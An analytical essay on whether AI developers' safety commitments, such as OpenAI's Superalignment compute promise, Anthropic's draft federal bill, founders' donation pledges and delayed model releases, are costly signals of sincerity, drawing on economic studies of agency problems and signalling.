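In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise benefited OpenAI at once. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". The promise would be expensive to keep, and nobody outside the company could see whether OpenAI kept it.

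OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised share. They said managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for the spare capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. Leike said publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind". In April 2026 the *New Yorker* put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, citing four people who had worked on or closely with it (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips.

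How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The 20% and 2% figures also have different bases. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the total would be 4% of the amount the promise was based on. On the most generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team, though that left no team to receive the computing power. The vagueness is a bad sign, because a promise that nobody can prove was broken does little to constrain a company.

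There are innocent explanations. Chips were scarce, and the *New Yorker* reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. After he resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work. But a sincere developer that had overpromised or changed its mind could have said so at the time, even if it was embarrassing, whereas OpenAI kept the credit for the promise until its staff complained.

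Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people from a disbanded team have reason to be bitter. Most said the trouble grew worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, but one said it went back to the start. The timing matters for motive, because a punishment for Sutskever's part in the affair would reveal less about OpenAI's view of safety than neglect from the beginning.

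These people also took a risk by talking. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Even if it was never enforced, the clause made silence less informative. Suppose half of departing employees would speak out about a broken safety promise if they were free to, but only one in 20 would under such an agreement. An observer who thinks a broken promise is 50% likely, and then hears nothing from someone who has just left, should lower that estimate to 33% if the person was free to speak, but only to 49% if the person was bound by the agreement.

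Together, the reports are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders in 2023 and 2024 would not give up much computing power for alignment research when they expected no one to check. The evidence is dated, since Sutskever, Leike and Murati have left, but Altman and Brockman were in charge then and stayed on.

### Exhibits and an abandoned plan

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Each side had to hand over documents that it would never have published, including emails between Altman and Sutskever and entries from Brockman's diary (The Verge, 2026).

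Lawyers chose the exhibits to win the case. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had abandoned the mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and, after his death, for his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the selection further by telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. A document about a skipped safety test might therefore never have reached the jury.

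Two weeks into testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document". That counts a little in OpenAI's favour, because Musk, a rich and angry opponent, had been looking for one. But he was looking for evidence that OpenAI had betrayed the charity, not that it had been careless about safety. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

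Private emails are also written for a reader. In June 2015, Altman emailed Musk a five-part plan for an AI laboratory while seeking his money, so anything he wrote there about the public good was part of a pitch. A diary is better evidence of motive because its author usually has nobody to persuade.

Hidden records can also reveal why a company did the right thing. The *New Yorker* reports that OpenAI's executives discussed a scheme in which national governments would bid against one another to fund the company. Brockman says it was never serious, but several people involved and documents from the time suggest that it was. OpenAI dropped the idea after employees talked of resigning. One insider thought Altman had given more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of provoking a war between great powers. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI had considered and rejected the scheme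 would have given the company too much credit.

### A bill for a few offices

In Jervis's terms, a company's public statements about regulation are signals, while its private lobbying is closer to an index because lobbyists are trying to change the law, not to impress anyone. The *New Yorker* reports that OpenAI lobbied against bills much like the rules Altman was publicly requesting. If that report is right, his public requests reveal very little about his motives.

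Anthropic faced this test in October 2026, when Politico obtained a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluators. The government could block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent danger of catastrophe, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill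 would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Parts of the leaked draft bill would suit Anthropic very well. It would make it much harder for the government to repeat June's forced shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted nearly three weeks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill's threshold is so high that no known incident has come near it. Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was putting its business interests ahead of safety. His main objection was that the draft offered less than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before the House.

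Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways. He observed that the powers Anthropic had cut back were the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. A sincere company that had just fought this administration in court might cut them back to prevent that abuse, while an insincere one would do it to protect its sales.

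Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reprinted. He said that the draft put ideas the company had published in June into legal language and copied the threshold from California law. Anthropic had also publicly stated its preference for federal rules when it endorsed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. On the main points, the company was asking for roughly the same things in private as in public, which is mildly to its credit.

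Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws needed changes to better match the June proposal, in which Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The company's private draft was less favourable to state authority than its public position, and it promised to correct this only after the leak. The discrepancy may have been due to careless drafting, but it favoured the company.

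One clause, by contrast, would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Like a limit on using AI to build better AI, this could hurt Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Even Mowshowitz called the clause a big improvement. The clause would be better evidence of sincerity if its threshold were low enough for a court to use it.

The draft was also less secret than an internal email. Congressional offices leak, and three people spoke to Politico about this bill, so Anthropic must have known that its critics might read the text. If it wrote with them in mind, the draft makes it look better than it should. Critics accuse the company of working behind the scenes to weaken earlier bills too, including California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, but they chose their examples to make a case against Anthropic, and some of their sources are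 unnamed. The marked-up bills that Anthropic's lobbyists sent back to legislators would be a more reliable record, because they would show clause by clause what the company wanted to weaken or strengthen. Legislators have copies and could publish them without asking Anthropic.

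## Costs that fall on the decision-makers themselves

When Anthropic turns away a customer, its shareholders bear most of the financial loss, while its leaders get the publicity and praise. Economists call this an *agency problem*. An agent, such as a chief executive, decides what to do with other people's money, and his interests may differ from theirs. A leader can therefore gain from a sacrifice that leaves the company worse off.

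### 1.3 cents on the dollar

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day of trading, the market valued the company at $1.75 trillion and Dario Amodei's fortune reached $22.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. If all of that fortune is in Anthropic's stock, he owns about 1.3% of the company (22.7/1,750), and each dollar of market value it loses costs him about 1.3 cents. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding at 3.2%, but that counts only Class A shares, and Anthropic has several other classes.

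The table applies this percentage to losses of different sizes. The first two losses are the illustrative figures used above for Anthropic's refusal of Chinese-controlled customers and its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon figure is again treated as lost profit.

| Loss to the company | Amodei's share of it | His share if he gave away 80% of his stock |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million (Chinese-controlled customers) | $2 million | $0.4 million |
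| $700 million (Pentagon dispute) | $9.1 million | $1.8 million |
| $17.5 billion (a 1% fall in the company's value) | $227 million | $45 million |

Suppose a chief executive doesn't care about safety but would pay $2 million of his own money to be admired as a responsible leader. If he owned the whole company, he would spend no more than $2 million of its money on this. With a 1.3% stake, he would spend up to about $154 million ($2 million / 0.013). The company would then take a real net loss on a safety measure, which is supposed to show that a developer is sincere, even though its leader wanted only admiration. He would drop the measure once it stopped winning him admiration, or when a spectacular launch promised to win him more.

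Amodei's stake is large for a chief executive. In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that the chief executive of a big American company typically lost $3.25 for every $1,000 his shareholders lost. Amodei would lose about $13. Most of his fortune is also in one company, so a 10% fall in its value would cost him about 10% of his wealth. The agency problem is therefore worst for modest sacrifices, such as a refused contract or a few weeks' delay. It matters less when a decision endangers the whole company, as a wide boycott might have done in February 2026.

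Anthropic's shareholders can do little to restrain its founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a special share. But the company warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. People who bought shares after reading the filing accepted some risk that Anthropic would spend their money on its mission.

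Whether the people paying for a sacrifice agreed to it affects what it reveals. Bénabou and Tirole (2010) give three reasons why companies do good deeds. A company may be taking a long view, expecting its apparent generosity to pay for itself later. It may be practising *delegated giving*, doing good on behalf of investors, customers or staff who want it done. Or its insiders may be giving its money to causes they favour themselves. If a company refuses a contract because it is taking a long view, the refusal is not evidence that anyone cares about safety. If the giving is delegated, the refusal is evidence of what the investors or customers value. Insider giving is only weak evidence of what the leaders value, because somebody else pays.

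### Do managers really do this?

Cheng, Hong and Shue (2012), in *Do Managers Do Good With Other Peoples’ Money?*, used the 2003 cut in the dividend tax to look for insider giving in American companies. The cut raised the amount that a shareholder in the top tax bracket kept from each dollar of dividends from about 61 cents to about 85 cents. A manager who owned 2% of his company therefore kept 1.7 cents of each dollar it paid out, up from 1.2 cents, so spending that dollar on good works instead became more expensive for him. If managers had been spending on good works for their own satisfaction, they should have cut back.

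The researchers measured good works with ratings by the firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini of how S&P 500 companies treated communities, employees and the environment, among other things. In 2003 and 2004, 42% of the companies scored below their own average for the previous two years. Companies whose insiders owned little stock were 9% more likely to do so. Their average score fell by 0.13 from a starting point of 0.56, while scores hardly changed at companies whose insiders owned a lot.

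A second test used shareholders' votes on proposals to improve how a company was governed. Whether a proposal gets 49% or 51% is close to chance, so companies where it narrowly failed should be otherwise similar to those where it narrowly passed. In the year of the vote, scores grew by about 2 points more at the companies where the proposal failed. This large difference, nearly one standard deviation, suggests that better-supervised managers spent less on good works.

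In the version Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, the biggest cuts came from companies with moderate insider ownership, whose market value also rose relative to other companies. The Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight* explains that managers with tiny stakes hardly notice a tax cut, while those with large stakes already had little reason to waste their company's money. This makes sense, but the 2012 draft compared only low and high ownership, so the result depends somewhat on how the researchers grouped companies. The ratings also do not cover anything like AI safety, and the tax cut could show only what managers did with the last dollar they spent on good works. The findings make it reasonable to suspect an AI company's leaders of buying admiration with company money, but they do not show how often this happens.

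### Two people who left

When people give up their own money, nobody else pays. An outsider can then ask how much of their wealth they gave up, whether they could get it back, and what they gained.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign its exit agreement, which would have banned him from criticising the company for life, and so risked losing shares he had already earned. He estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Press reports valued them at about $1.7 million, so losing them would have left the family with about $300,000.

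Kokotajlo eventually kept his shares. After a Vox journalist exposed the exit terms in May 2024, OpenAI told its former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. But Kokotajlo could not have relied on that when he refused to sign. Even if he had thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would take the shares, his expected loss was more than 40% of what his family owned. He later became well known for forecasting AI's dangers, but few people had heard of the exit terms when he turned them down, and refusing to sign a secret agreement was not an obvious route to fame. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. OpenAI's retreat is poor evidence of its motives, because the public and its own staff were pressuring it by then.

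Jacob Coxon's case differs because he gave up shares he had yet to earn. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, ten weeks before its stock market debut, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. A researcher might, for example, have a $4 million grant that vests over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first year. If he left after 11 months, he would lose the $1 million due a month later and the chance to earn the other $3 million. A new employer might replace some of this, though few could offer shares that were about to rise so much in value. The size of Coxon's grant isn't public, but he couldn't get it back once he had left, and Anthropic's plans to go public were already known.

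Coxon's post announcing his resignation drew more than 170 million views, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. An audience that large would have pleased someone who wanted fame or someone who sincerely wanted to warn people, but neither could have expected a post to spread so far. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also lists Coxon among the Anthropic staff who have promised to give away at least 10% of their income. He may therefore have valued some of the money because he could use it to help others, which makes the loss a little less personal, though it is still a real loss.

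Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed his own warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His resignation is only indirect evidence about Anthropic. He had worked for both companies and knew things outsiders don't, but he could have misjudged them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares Coxon's fear but disagrees about whether to work on the danger from inside. He has publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, and he has stayed at the company.

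A single resignation is also weak evidence about a company's sincerity. Suppose that in a year one employee in 2,000 would resign in protest from a sincere company and one in 1,000 from an insincere one. With Anthropic's 5,300 employees, the probability of at least one such resignation would be 93% if the company were sincere and over 99% if it were not. Learning that somebody resigned would therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 48%. The outsider would learn far more from how many people leave and how much they know.

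People who leave for a rival usually give up less. Jan Leike, a former leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning in 2024. His complaints may have been justified, but Anthropic was also growing fast, so the move alone is weak evidence that he would accept a loss for safety.

### The founders' own exit

Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI around the start of 2021. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of its charter, the document that commits it to developing AI safely. The founders gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory because, by their account, they wanted a company that put safety first.

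Ambitious people often quarrel with their employer and start a competitor. An executive indifferent to safety could have made the same move and given the same explanation, and the founders have since become billionaires. Whether they could have predicted this depends on what they knew in 2021. Unlike Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, the move was at least partly an investment. But evidence about the founders is more useful to an outsider than evidence about Coxon, because the founders still run the company.

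### Eighty per cent

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. Amodei announced the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it in its prospectus. If he keeps it, he will give away about $18.2 billion at the November share price and have about $4.5 billion left.

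As a share of wealth, this is close to what Kokotajlo risked, but the two losses would feel very different. At a 3% annual return, $4.5 billion yields about $136 million a year, so Amodei would never have to economise. The gift would also cost him less than its market value. If a founder living in California sold $100 of shares that had cost her almost nothing, she would owe about $37 in federal and state taxes. Giving the shares away would therefore cost her only $63, and less if she could deduct the gift from her taxable income.

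World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that Anthropic described the founders' pledge in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have set no dates and named no recipients. Takvim noted in late November that they had not yet distributed any money.

Some shares may already have gone to charity, though. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4,621,120 shares held by *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a charity whose donors cannot take their money back but can recommend where it goes. Those shares were worth about $440 million at the November price. The prospectus figures don't show whether Amodei gave all of them, but if he did, he has completed about 2.4% of his pledge. Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million at the offering price, and it is not yet known what they will do with the proceeds.

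Anthropic's founders could have done more to bind themselves. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and if the founders face similar limits, it is too early to hold the lack of transfers against them. They could still sign an enforceable promise to transfer the shares by a set date.

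Such promises have a mixed record. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth and isn't binding either. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of its original American members grew by 283% over 15 years. Much of what they gave went into private foundations rather than directly to charities. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have signed. In 2015 Zuckerberg also promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares over his lifetime, a larger fraction than the Anthropic founders have offered. Few people take that as evidence that Meta is careful with AI.

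Fewer than one billionaire in ten has signed the Giving Pledge, although signers pay nothing at the time. Most apparently dislike making a promise that journalists might later check. Suppose that 90% of founders who intended to give their money away would announce a revocable pledge, and 60% of those who didn't. The announcement would raise the chance that founders were acting in good faith from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, 70% of the genuine givers and 10% of the others would have transferred a quarter of the stock. The chance would then rise to 91% if the founders had made the transfer and fall to 33% if they hadn't. American law requires a listed company's directors and senior officers to report gifts of its stock within two business days, so outsiders can track most of these transfers.

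Amodei had also pledged to give long before this. In 2010, as a student, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least 10% of their income. That earlier pledge makes it more likely that he means what he says about the 80%. But generous people aren't always careful. Sam Bankman-Fried took the same 10% pledge and was one of the best-known donors in the movement behind it, and he is serving 25 years for fraud. A founder could sincerely want to spend billions on malaria or animal welfare and still release a dangerous model too early, perhaps because a successful company would have more to give.

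### What the founders keep

A founder's influence over Anthropic doesn't depend much on the stock he has promised to give away. According to World Journal, a founder keeps his vote on the special share as long as he holds at least 2% of the Class A stock he had when the company went public. Amodei could give away all but about $450 million of his shares and still have one of the seven votes that decide how to use the 50.1%. Someone who mainly wants to shape how AI develops would therefore give up less by donating the stock than by losing the vote.

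The pledge also changes his incentives, if he intends to keep it and doesn't care how much charities receive. With 80% of his stock promised away, he loses only about a quarter of a cent for each dollar the company loses. That makes him less tempted to cut corners to raise the share price. But he also loses less when the company gives up money for praise, so Anthropic's later sacrifices reveal less about his motives. If he does care about the charities, both effects are weaker, because he has a reason to want his whole stake to grow.

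Giving can also buy influence. In the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, the campaign group argued that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the organisations working on AI safety and were "roughly" their only funder, which discouraged those organisations from criticising the company. The 80% pledge could strengthen that influence. The group led the MisAnthropic statement against the company, and its claim about funding seems exaggerated, since Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz set up, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. But Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, so safety groups may not find many donors with no connection to the company.

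A promise to donate, with no dates or recipients, could silence critics more cheaply than actual donations. Suppose a safety group with an annual budget of $5 million thinks it has a 10% chance of a $20 million grant from one of the founders, and that publicly attacking Anthropic would halve that chance. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $1 million, a fifth of its budget, even though the founders haven't spent anything yet. A hundred groups could make the same calculation about the same money. This could happen without the founders intending it, and they could largely prevent it by giving the money early to independent grantmakers they had no say over, or by funding some of their critics.

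Donations may also win goodwill elsewhere. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children that bears the president's name. The money may help children, but it would also please an administration that is still fighting Anthropic in court.

### The company's five per cent

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would also put 5% of its shares, worth about $87 billion at the November price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. According to thezvi, Amodei listed the contribution among Anthropic's costly acts.

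Shareholders will bear nearly all of the cost. With a 1.3% stake, Amodei would bear about $1.1 billion of it, and only gradually. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Moving shares into it therefore gives nothing away yet, and other shareholders lose only when the fund sells the shares or transfers them to someone else. Unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, though Anthropic says it will report on its activities.

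Anthropic announced the plan before its shares went on sale, so new investors could allow for it in the price they paid. The economist Jay Ritter made this point in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, saying that the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying". To the extent that they paid less, the cost falls on those who already owned shares, including the founders, staff and early investors. This counts as delegated giving if those owners approved it willingly. The plan is also mainly a way to share wealth. Anthropic's own example of what the fund might address was AI's effect on jobs, so the gift is better evidence that the company wants to be fair, or to be seen as fair, than that it would delay a dangerous model.

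OpenAI has put far more of its stock outside its executives' private ownership. Its nonprofit foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, when the company restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit already controlled the business, and regulators in California and Delaware had to be satisfied that it received fair value, so the stake wasn't a gift from OpenAI's leaders.

Sam Altman has less money in OpenAI than Amodei has in Anthropic. He told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, although he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. If that were still true, a safety measure that cost OpenAI $1 billion would cost him almost nothing directly, and he would not profit directly from skipping one. He could still be affected through his other investments, because he has owned large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Reddit.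 He and his husband signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, committing to give away most of their wealth. Altman's lack of shares is evidence that he didn't insist on the usual reward for running such a company, but he kept the position, and many people would value running OpenAI more than the stock.

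## Costs paid before the benefits could be foreseen

Sam Altman took no shares when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion, so 1% of it was worth $5 billion. But in 2019 he gave up only a small chance of a fortune, and how much that reveals about his motives depends on how large the chance looked to him then.

An outsider should judge a developer's sacrifice by the costs and benefits the developer expected when it made the choice. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a safety measure, and the public unexpectedly rewards it with business worth 400, leaving it 300 richer. If the developer had thought this windfall only 5% likely, its expected value was 20 (0.05 × 400). A developer that cared only about profit would have expected to lose 80 and declined, while a sincere one would have gone ahead if it valued the added safety at more than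 80. To explain the act as self-interest, a critic would have to show that the developer thought the windfall at least 25% likely, the point at which the expected benefit covers the 100 spent.

A 5% chance can still tempt an insincere developer if the prize is big enough. Here the prize would have to be more than 2,000, and technology founders often make such bets.

A developer that adopts a safety measure expecting it to cost 10 has agreed to pay only 10, even if the measure ends up costing 1,000. An insincere developer would have done the same for a little praise. Better evidence may come later, if the developer learns the real cost while it can still back out. If stopping would save 500 of the 1,000 and continuing would bring private benefits of 50, a developer that continues must value the added safety at 450 or more.

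| | Benefit foreseen | Benefit not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost foreseen | Informative only if the expected cost was larger than the expected benefit | Strong evidence of sincerity, even if the act later proved profitable |
| Cost not foreseen | Weak evidence, because the act looked like a bargain | Weak evidence, because little seemed to be at stake |

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement belongs in the top right-hand cell, because he foresaw the possible loss but not the fame.

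People tend to judge decisions partly by how they turned out, not only by what could be foreseen. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that students tended to rate the same medical decision as better when it turned out well. Outcomes are some evidence of what a company expected, as with the surge of new Claude users after Anthropic refused the Pentagon. But records from the time of the decision and the behaviour of competitors who had the same information are better evidence.

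### Deciding without calculating

A developer can't be acting for a benefit it cannot foresee. Some people choose not to work out what they will lose or gain from a good deed, and others seem to trust them more for it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a mathematical model. In each round, a player receives a sealed envelope containing the size of her temptation to cheat, which is usually small but occasionally large. She chooses whether to open it, then whether to cooperate or cheat. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to keep playing.

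Suppose she earns 1 whenever she cooperates, and the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round. A lasting partnership is then worth 5 to her (1/0.2). Cheating has an 80% chance of earning her 2 and a 20% chance of earning her 10. If she opens the envelope and finds a 10, she will cheat, because 10 is more than 5. If she leaves it shut, cheating is worth only 3.6 on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10), so she cooperates.

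Her partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she cheats. He therefore loses 0.2 a round on average with a player who cheats only when the temptation is large, so he does better to leave anyone who opens the envelope. Because he would leave, she has no reason to look. In the researchers' simulations, strategies spread when they paid well, and some populations settled into this arrangement while others ended with everybody cheating. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion without repeated rounds.

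The player in this model may be entirely selfish, since leaving the envelope shut earns her a partner's trust. Her partner still learns that she will cooperate even when cheating would benefit her most, which is what outsiders want to know about an AI developer.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, participants who could help someone else chose whether to find out exactly what it would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more than people who helped after calculating, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

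Later tests of the result have been mixed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one finding from each of 26 published papers, including this one. The finding was among the 12 that failed to replicate, in a test with 1,826 participants compared with the original 735. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* again found that people trusted helpers who had not checked the cost, but the effect did not extend to people who punished wrongdoers without checking. That project included five experiments with a planned sample of 13,060, according to its researchers' post *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*. The result for helpers is therefore plausible but not secure.

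Hoffman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third person while believing that nobody would have a chance to repay them.

A company can't easily win trust by declining to calculate what a decision will cost, because its directors are supposed to know, and outsiders can't see whether they did the calculation in private. A company that couldn't foresee a benefit also differs from one that chose not to look. Its ignorance rules out that benefit as a motive for the act, but doesn't show how the company will behave once it can calculate the reward.

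### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, with donors pledging $1 billion. Nobody could own shares in it, so the founders seemed to be giving up any chance of getting rich from their work. But emails that later came out in the dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk show that the founders privately discussed how a public-spirited laboratory could pay and attract its staff. In May 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Musk that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff received "startup-like compensation if it works". In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that sharing research openly was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

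The cost of founding OpenAI as a nonprofit looked much smaller in 2015 than it does now. The best guide to what an AI laboratory might be worth was Google's purchase of DeepMind the year before, reportedly for more than $500 million. If OpenAI's founders gave themselves a 10% chance of a $500 million sale, they were giving up an expected value of about $50 million between them. The nonprofit therefore belongs in the bottom left-hand cell of the table, because the founders foresaw its benefits but not how large the cost would become. They may well have been sincere, but the decision is weak evidence that they were.

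In March 2019, after realising that advanced AI would need billions of dollars, OpenAI created a company that investors could buy into, but capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit, which still controlled the company.

The cost of the cap depended on how seriously people took OpenAI's ambitions. Suppose an investor thought there was one chance in 1,000 that her $10 million would otherwise grow to $3 billion. The cap would take $2 billion from her in that case, so its expected cost was $2 million. Someone who put the chance at one in 20 would expect to lose $100 million. When OpenAI announced the cap, it predicted that success would produce vastly more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The sacrifice its leaders were making, or asking of their investors and staff, was therefore large if they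 believed this and very small if they thought it was hype.

A promise to limit profits also costs less if the people making it expect to escape it. If OpenAI's leaders thought there was a 50% chance that the company would drop its profit cap before it mattered, the expected cost would be halved. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, when investors received ordinary shares. Its leaders may have meant the cap in 2019 and later decided that they couldn't raise enough money with it. Either way, outsiders can now learn little from the cap about how much profit OpenAI would give up.

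### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing English, and said that the full version was too dangerous to release. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the decision came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who made the public case for it, while Dario Amodei led the researchers who built the model.

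OpenAI sacrificed little by delaying. It had nothing to sell until the following year, so it lost no customers, and it released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI did annoy many researchers, some of whom accused it of seeking publicity.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model certainly got publicity. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, so it must have expected some coverage, though perhaps not so much. It was also about to look for investors. It announced its for-profit company less than four weeks later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In OpenAI's favour, its charter had already said in April 2018 that it expected to publish less of its research for reasons of safety and security, so it did not invent the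 principle for GPT-2. But OpenAI gave up so little by withholding the model that an insincere developer could easily have made the same decision.

After GPT-2, any developer could foresee that calling a model dangerous would attract attention. Clark and Amodei knew this better than most, and both co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and Claude followed in March 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI, and thought that the world had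 probably gained a few months.

CSET had already praised the delay in a 2023 paper as a successful costly signal, and contrasted it with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which it considered less successful. It treated the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost, and wrote that Anthropic was trying to promote careful habits across the industry, not to recover its losses by gaining market share. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise for a competitor is more credible than a friend's would be. But she voted to remove Altman a few weeks later, so she may not have been inclined to favour OpenAI anyway.

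By the time CSET wrote, ChatGPT's success had made Anthropic's loss from waiting look enormous. Suppose the lead Anthropic gave up turned out to be worth 1,000. The expected loss from waiting would have been 10 if Anthropic had thought in the summer of 2022 that chatbots had a 1% chance of becoming so popular, and 200 if it had put the chance at 20%.

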